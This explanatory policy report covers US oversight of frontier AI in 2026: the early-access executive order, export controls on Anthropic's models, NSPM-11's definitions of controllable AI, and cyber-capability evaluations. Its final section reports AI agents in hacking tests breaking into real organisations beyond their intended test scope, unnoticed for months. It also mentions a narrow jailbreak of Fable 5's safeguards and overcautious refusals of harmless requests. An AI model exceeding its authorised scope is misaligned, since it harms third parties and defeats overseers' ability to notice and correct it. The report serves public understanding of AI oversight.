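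Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that some people familiar with the plans said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not come. Sacks also seems to have played a part. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cited reports that he phoned Trump that morning, to the surprise of White House staff. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, said he had spoken to the president the night before. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory.

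Gizmodo also published the leaked draft, which makes Trump's objection look a little odd because the proposed reviews were voluntary and the draft already stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing. Still, his stated reason explains what happened next better than the missing guests do. If attendance had been the only problem, he could have signed the same text on another day. Instead, the version he signed on 2 June cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30.

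Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the framework voluntary. It also reported that he and another official, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. That sentence and the voluntary framework were already in the May draft, so if Sacks won those arguments, he did so before that draft. The cut to 30 days is the only important change for developers between the draft and the order.

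### What the June 2026 order says

| Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to strengthen civilian agencies' defences and help infrastructure operators get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July 2026 |
| A classified test of models' hacking ability, and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NSA's director setting the threshold | 1 August 2026 |
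| A voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August 2026 |
| Wider recruitment of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 |

The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. Coordination matters more when many organisations have capable models, because they may all scan the same popular program and overwhelm its few maintainers with duplicate reports. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could also attract attackers. A list of serious unpatched flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

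CSIS questioned whether the Treasury should lead the clearinghouse when most of the government's technical expertise is elsewhere. It also thought the order gave too much influence to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The point about the Treasury is fair, although banks are an obvious target and Bessent had taken an early interest. The point about Wiles is weaker, because the order has agencies consult her through the National Cyber Director and leaves the threshold to the NSA's director.

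Keeping the tests of hacking ability secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, and for foreign governments to learn what American officials are worried about. But it prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know what the threshold is until it asks about a particular model.

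The order does not define "trusted partners", but they are to receive covered frontier models early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Developers and the government would choose them together. In April, Anthropic had decided for itself who got early access, so the order gives officials a say in that decision, at least when a developer agrees to take part.

Reports disagree about when the 30 days fall. Many, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, put them before a model's public release. The Congressional Research Service puts them before the model's release to "other trusted partners", as does the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

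The Federal Register text supports the Congressional Research Service's and Skadden's reading. It describes government access for "up to 30 days" before developers plan to release a model to "other trusted partners". The leaked May draft used the same wording but with 90 days. The government therefore sees the model first, selected companies see it next, and the public gets it later or not at all. If a developer released a model to everyone at once, the 30 days would presumably come before that release, but the order does not cover this case.

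The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order, although the unpublished August framework may be more specific. The order doesn't cover what officials should do if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

### How fast the models are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute measures a model's cyber capability by how long a human expert would need for tasks the model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

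These estimates are rough because only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure the extent of its ability. The institute also used simulated networks, but models soon beat those too.

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
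| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was much harder than the earlier networks. It followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to take much longer to solve. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called this a rapid advance since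 April.

The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not get the same help just by asking. Nobody was actively defending Zero Energy, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. The model was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion.

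Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI reserves that rating mainly for models that can break into many hardened real-world systems without human help. The British institute said its results supported the rating. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and neither attacked an operating power company with its own security staff.

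There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In early November the NCSC said that software makers were fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate, including more than a thousand in the core of Linux in one month, but that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper more than it has made new kinds possible.

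### Is 30 days long enough?

Thirty days should be enough to run tests that already exist. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network between 10 and 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released the model. But the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. American testers who wait for a new model before preparing a harder test will run out of time whether they have 30 days or 90, so they have to do most of the work between releases.

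The window also looks short but tolerable next to the pace of improvement. If abilities double every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, they grow over a given period by:

growth = 2^(days ÷ 143)

This comes to about 16% over 30 days and about 55% over 90 days. A government with exclusive access to a model for 90 days might therefore finish its review when rival developers were about to release a considerably better one. The real figures could be higher, since the newest models have exceeded the trend.

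Cutting the government's period of exclusive access to the model from 90 days to 30 may have helped defenders, although it was probably also a concession to industry, as CSIS treats it. Banks and utilities do not benefit from that period. Their own early access begins when it ends, and the order does not say how long they should have before the public release. This second period matters more for critical infrastructure than the first, because few of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were patched when Anthropic announced it.

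Downloadable models limit how long any head start can last. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, these models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025, though the institute cautioned that downloadable models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. They can also be much cheaper to use: one attempt to hack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Utilities that take more than half a year to install a patch could face attackers with comparable tools even if every American developer cooperates fully with the government.

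Models also change between releases. The version of Mythos Preview that beat Cooling Tower in May was an update of the one that failed in April. The order calls for access to "models" and does not mention updates, so a developer could reasonably think one review was enough.

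## Is government review of new models still voluntary?

Formally, a developer can release a new model without asking the government. Trump wrote in the June 2026 order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, his Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back a model at the White House's request.

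In the White House text of the order, Trump's disclaimer applies to only one section. A later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including export controls.

### The May 2026 testing agreements

Voluntary review began before the order. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

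Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST described any resulting product improvements as voluntary. It did not disclose whether a test had ever delayed a release.

These agreements are the best evidence for the White House's view that review is a partnership. The companies signed them before the June order and before the government had used export controls against a specific frontier model.

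### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. American officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

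The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Biden's diffusion rule would have restricted where companies could send model weights. The directive went further in one respect by stopping foreigners from using the models at all.

The department appears to have sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export and is much quicker to issue than a general rule. Four House members, two from each party, questioned the legal basis in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They believed the department had used a regulation on military intelligence, and asked what evidence there was of military intelligence use. They also asked whether officials had skipped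 the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. The questions were reasonable, since the public evidence concerned a way around a commercial model's safeguards, not a foreign spy agency using the model.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. The company later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

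Anthropic repeated the work with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in Amazon's report.

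The government could reasonably have worried that someone might find a broader jailbreak next. Fable 5 had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a broader jailbreak would have been much more dangerous than the same jailbreak in a weaker model. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But no tester had found one, and Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

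Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's position that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

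Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, this is the strongest evidence that review was not really voluntary, because the government compelled Anthropic after it declined.

### How Anthropic got its models back

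Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove said the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, but Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved, Newsday reported.

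Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens a model's requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is the only source for CAISI's view, but if CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed to take the model away from everyone.

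Anthropic also promised to:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- notify the government about serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. But officials were keeping the company's best products off the market while it negotiated with them, so it was hardly free to refuse. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what Anthropic had agreed to.

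### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, customers first had to get government clearance. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from users, including people defending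 computer systems.

The request could not have followed the procedure in Trump's order, because that procedure did not exist yet. OpenAI executives said so in a briefing that day, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, an article reposted by the University of Georgia. The company also judged that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

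CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", according to *Scoop* (2026). A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But Smillie reported that OpenAI had also said it had a green light from the government. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

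The official was right about the law, since no rule required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI was deciding two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to Anthropic. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI with export controls, though Anthropic's example may have made a threat unnecessary. Altman was fairly positive afterwards, describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and saying government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

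### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but not yet public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they had some idea of what to expect, but smaller developers and the three companies' customers may not have.

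On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which laws it would use to restrict a model, how a company could contest a decision, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked what authority officials had to request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. They wanted answers within 30 days and, ultimately, a law.

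Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This goes beyond the early access described in Trump's order, which covers only models above the hacking threshold. The agency has a practical reason to want more, since it cannot be sure that a model falls below the threshold without testing it. But the order does not let it demand a model from anyone.

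The next major release seems to have gone more smoothly, as Altman had predicted. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, and promised access for paying ChatGPT users within days. Unlike GPT-5.6, Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had itself slowed the release to add safety tests, and had limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

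A more dangerous model thus reached the public with less visible government intervention. Officials may have examined Astra early and agreed to the limits, as the framework intended, or they may have had little involvement. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they have the same difficulty with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results, but there is no public list of covered frontier models showing how the NSA classified either model.

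### Can a company refuse?

Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge temporarily blocked both actions on 27 March 2026, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*.

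The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

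Neither court ruled on whether a developer can decline pre-release review. The California ruling suggests that officials cannot punish a company for criticising them, but withholding a model from testers isn't obviously speech. The appeals ruling lets the government drop a supplier it distrusts, though a company with enough private customers could survive losing government business.

Export controls are a much bigger threat because they can affect all of a company's customers. Anthropic complied with the June directive and negotiated, so the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the department had used its powers lawfully. The company was also preparing to go public, and Bove pointed out that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again.

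A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any known rule, but it can't find out in advance what the consequences will be.

### Partnership or licensing?

The White House says that review is a partnership and that companies make their own release decisions. This is consistent with the CAISI agreements and the text of the order, but not with what happened to Fable 5. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use the model, and for part of that time Lutnick personally approved a list of who could have Mythos 5. The official's July statement that release decisions rested "entirely" with companies came one week after those controls ended.

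The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one and Congress did not explicitly authorize it. That description fits June and early July, when one company lost its products and another waited for what it called a green light. Bloomberg reporters reached much the same conclusion about the directive in *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), published in Insurance Journal.

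The argument describes later events less convincingly. A licensing system requires every developer to get permission, whereas the public record contains one compulsory withdrawal and one request. The launch of GPT-6 Astra looks more like a company following its own rules. Congress has also given the Commerce Department broad authority over exports, so the legal dispute is about whether that authority covers a case like this one.

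The center also warns that a president could favour a political party or a company in which his family has invested. It presents both abuses as hypothetical and has no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the directive but took a similar position, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

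In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu is more concerned with whether the government's tests are any good. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access.

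Outside assessors could improve the secret tests without revealing them to developers or foreign governments. However, several of these centres depend on funding from the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, so they are less independent of it than of AI companies. The proposal also would not have prevented the dispute in June, which began with a jailbreak and a decision by the Commerce Department. That department can act whether or not the NSA has classified a model correctly.

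Industry's main complaint is unpredictability. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned after Trump signed the order that developers might not know in advance whether a model met the classified criteria, and that voluntary schemes tend to come to be expected once most companies join. Businesses that use the models have a related problem, because their foreign staff could be using a restricted model without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig advised these businesses to find every internal tool that might call on one.

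The events of June support this complaint. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before launch, but the government still blocked its model three days after release. Brad Carson, president of ARI, accepted that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but said the Anthropic decision did not follow a "clear, rules-based process".

The senators added that uncertainty drives customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the directive. Investors may have expected customers to switch, but the rise does not show that they did. The senators' other example was a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused to help. Those refusals are a problem with overcautious safeguards, which government pressure could make worse, as it did when Anthropic's new classifier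 began blocking more harmless requests.

The secrecy makes several of these disagreements impossible to settle. Outsiders cannot compare Fable 5 with the models that stayed on sale, because the department has not published the evaluation behind its directive. They also do not know which of OpenAI's "many changes" to GPT-5.6 officials had asked for, or whether those changes made it safer. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, but disclosing how a company can appeal seems unlikely to help them.

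### How the burden compares with Biden's

| | Reporting under the 2023 order | Review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, but the government can still use export controls |
| What triggers it | A published amount of computing used in training | For covered frontier models, a classified level of hacking ability |
| What developers provide | Training plans, security measures and the results of any safety tests | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days under the order |
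| Effect on releases | None | A 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 and 18 days of export controls on Fable 5 |

Biden's requirements were legally stricter than the Trump administration's review system but much less demanding in practice. Even the expanded version that officials proposed in 2024 would have taken little of a large company's time and given the government no say over a model's launch. The Center for American Progress reasonably calls Biden's requirements small compared with what Trump's administration has built.

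The extra burden may be justified, because officials learn far more from a model than from a report about it, and the danger from hacking was much better established by 2026 than in 2023. But developers could read Biden's proposed rule, work out whether it applied to them and object before it took effect. In 2026, most developers could do none of this with the framework, and those that had seen a draft still could not rule out another letter from the Commerce Department.

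## What has the government said about losing control of AI?

In 2023 Biden treated a model's ability to escape human control as a danger that justified federal oversight. Trump's officials have mostly treated control as a quality the military should demand in the AI it buys. In 2026 models from three American companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, but federal rules still don't appear to require developers to test for such behaviour or report it.

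### The wording from 2023 to 2025

Biden's 2023 executive order defined dual-use foundation models to include those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Developers of such models had to report any self-replication tests they had run.

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden asked for tests of autonomy, which measure what a model can do without help, such as finishing a long task or building another model. Tests for deception instead check whether a model misleads the people supervising it. A model could be autonomous without being deceptive, or the reverse.

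The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had adopted almost the same rule in its 2022 nuclear strategy. Under the rule, the people involved could still rely on an AI system's mistaken warning of an attack.

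Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left loss of control out of its list of dangers to test for, but a separate passage dealt with the technical problem behind it. Officials acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on three subjects:

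- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model;
- control systems;
- robustness against attempts to make a model fail.

Officials justified the programme mainly by the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, though many researchers who worry about loss of control would have asked for the same programme. The officials' justification is a good reason to study the systems the government uses, but a weaker reason to study an experimental model that a company runs only on its own computers. Some of the trouble in 2026 occurred in models of that kind.

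### What NSPM-11 means by control

Trump made control a requirement in NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June 2026. He told the military, intelligence and other security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House text defines each word:

- **Reliable:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robust:** it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
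- **Steerable:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllable:** people can monitor what it does and what results, and can take corrective action.

Suppose the army uses an AI agent to send supplies to its bases. A reliable agent delivers them on an ordinary day, and a robust one still delivers them when half the road reports are wrong. If the agent is steerable, officers can make it put medicine ahead of fuel. If it is controllable, they can tell if it starts commandeering ambulances and stop it.

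Controllability is close to the opposite of loss of control. Trump's definition is weaker than Biden's 2023 wording in one respect, because it does not mention deception. This matters because monitoring works only if the system does not hide what it is doing. Trump also defined "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions, attacks and recovery from them, but the term appears nowhere else in the public memorandum.

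NSPM-11 also uses "control" for two other things, one of which is control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of its models was the obvious background. In January the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

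The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* pointed out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. The government's reasoning is easy to follow, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. The demand is hard to meet while a model runs on the supplier's computers, but easier when it runs on the government's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* notes that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks.

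The other is the chain of command, which Trump defined as the succession of individuals who exercise "authority, direction, and control" to accomplish a lawful objective. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their staff use AI. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official similarly said that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This establishes who is responsible for a mistake but does not give an officer the technical means to notice or stop one.

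The three kinds of control can conflict. If a supplier discovered that a model it had delivered was concealing errors, it might be safest to change or suspend the model within hours. Under NSPM-11 the supplier would first need approval, and the memorandum sets no deadline for urgent decisions. Requiring approval may work well if the right officer is available and understands the problem. The officer will know what depends on the model, though the supplier will usually understand the model itself better.

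In separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree somewhat about how new the memo's approach is. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a change from voluntary testing by a civilian standards body to testing by the security agencies, with assurance as a term of the contract. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" and considers the language on human accountability consistent with Biden's, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it.

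Horowitz is right about the principles, but Trump also removed some of the detail. He rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework with the nuclear rule. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 contained no equivalent to the framework, which had prohibited certain uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump ordered a new governance policy for national security systems by 3 September, but officials do not appear to have published one.

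The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so the clearest public instruction on the subject from a president to the agencies is gone. This does not mean that AI may now launch nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's own rule came before Biden's framework, Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence law for 2025, and Trump's classified annex may cover the subject.

### The autonomous-weapons directive

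Trump also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets without further human involvement, contrary to many news reports. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can mean deciding where and when to use a weapon, without anyone approving each shot.

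The directive is nevertheless the most detailed federal rule on keeping an AI system within its operators' intentions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. If the system changes, for example through machine learning, the Pentagon must test it again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need.

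The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive doesn't require that. By its definitions, a human is in the loop only when an operator has selected the targets, and it also allows weapons that select their own.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also feared that an enemy could manipulate a hastily built system into causing such an accident, to make an ally stop hosting American forces. Horowitz thought an update made sense because the technology was changing fast. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without replacing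 them.

As of early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It must notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, so they may know of a revision that the public has not seen. Work on the weapons has continued. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and an internal memo calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

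Existing rules may restrain the Pentagon less than their wording suggests. A congressional watchdog reported in October that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The directive also exempts autonomous hacking tools, and AI agents were hacking when they caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

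### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it was the second time the company's models had broken out, and that staff did not realise until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI then found more escapes. Aaj News' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* cites a source who called these limited and did not believe any of the agents had left OpenAI's network.

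OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. The break-ins dated back to April. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and raised the number of models involved to four.

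Meta reported a similar case. It had asked a model to hack a fictitious company in a test environment, but the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to tests run with Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Irregular said it had fixed the problems and was writing new standards for safe testing.

Human error accounts for much of what happened in Anthropic's tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out." The models had orders to hack something and attacked the wrong targets. The testers had also left off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products.

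No model is known to have resisted being switched off in these incidents, so they were not loss of control in the full sense. But Anthropic found break-ins from as early as April only when it reviewed its records in July, and people cannot correct a system when they don't know what it is doing. That makes the failure to notice more worrying than the break-ins themselves, which did limited damage.

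### The federal response

In the White House's first public response, an official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been briefed on the OpenAI incident and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August officials were working with companies on safety measures that they kept secret, and that lawmakers were calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

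The administration finished its framework for testing new models at about the same time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that this came weeks after the break-ins, but Trump had set the deadline in June. The framework's hacking tests could usefully show that a model can break into Hugging Face, but not whether it would do so unasked.

Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties also proposed security audits of the most powerful models by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In the September accord, six companies voluntarily accepted outside audits and internal controls.

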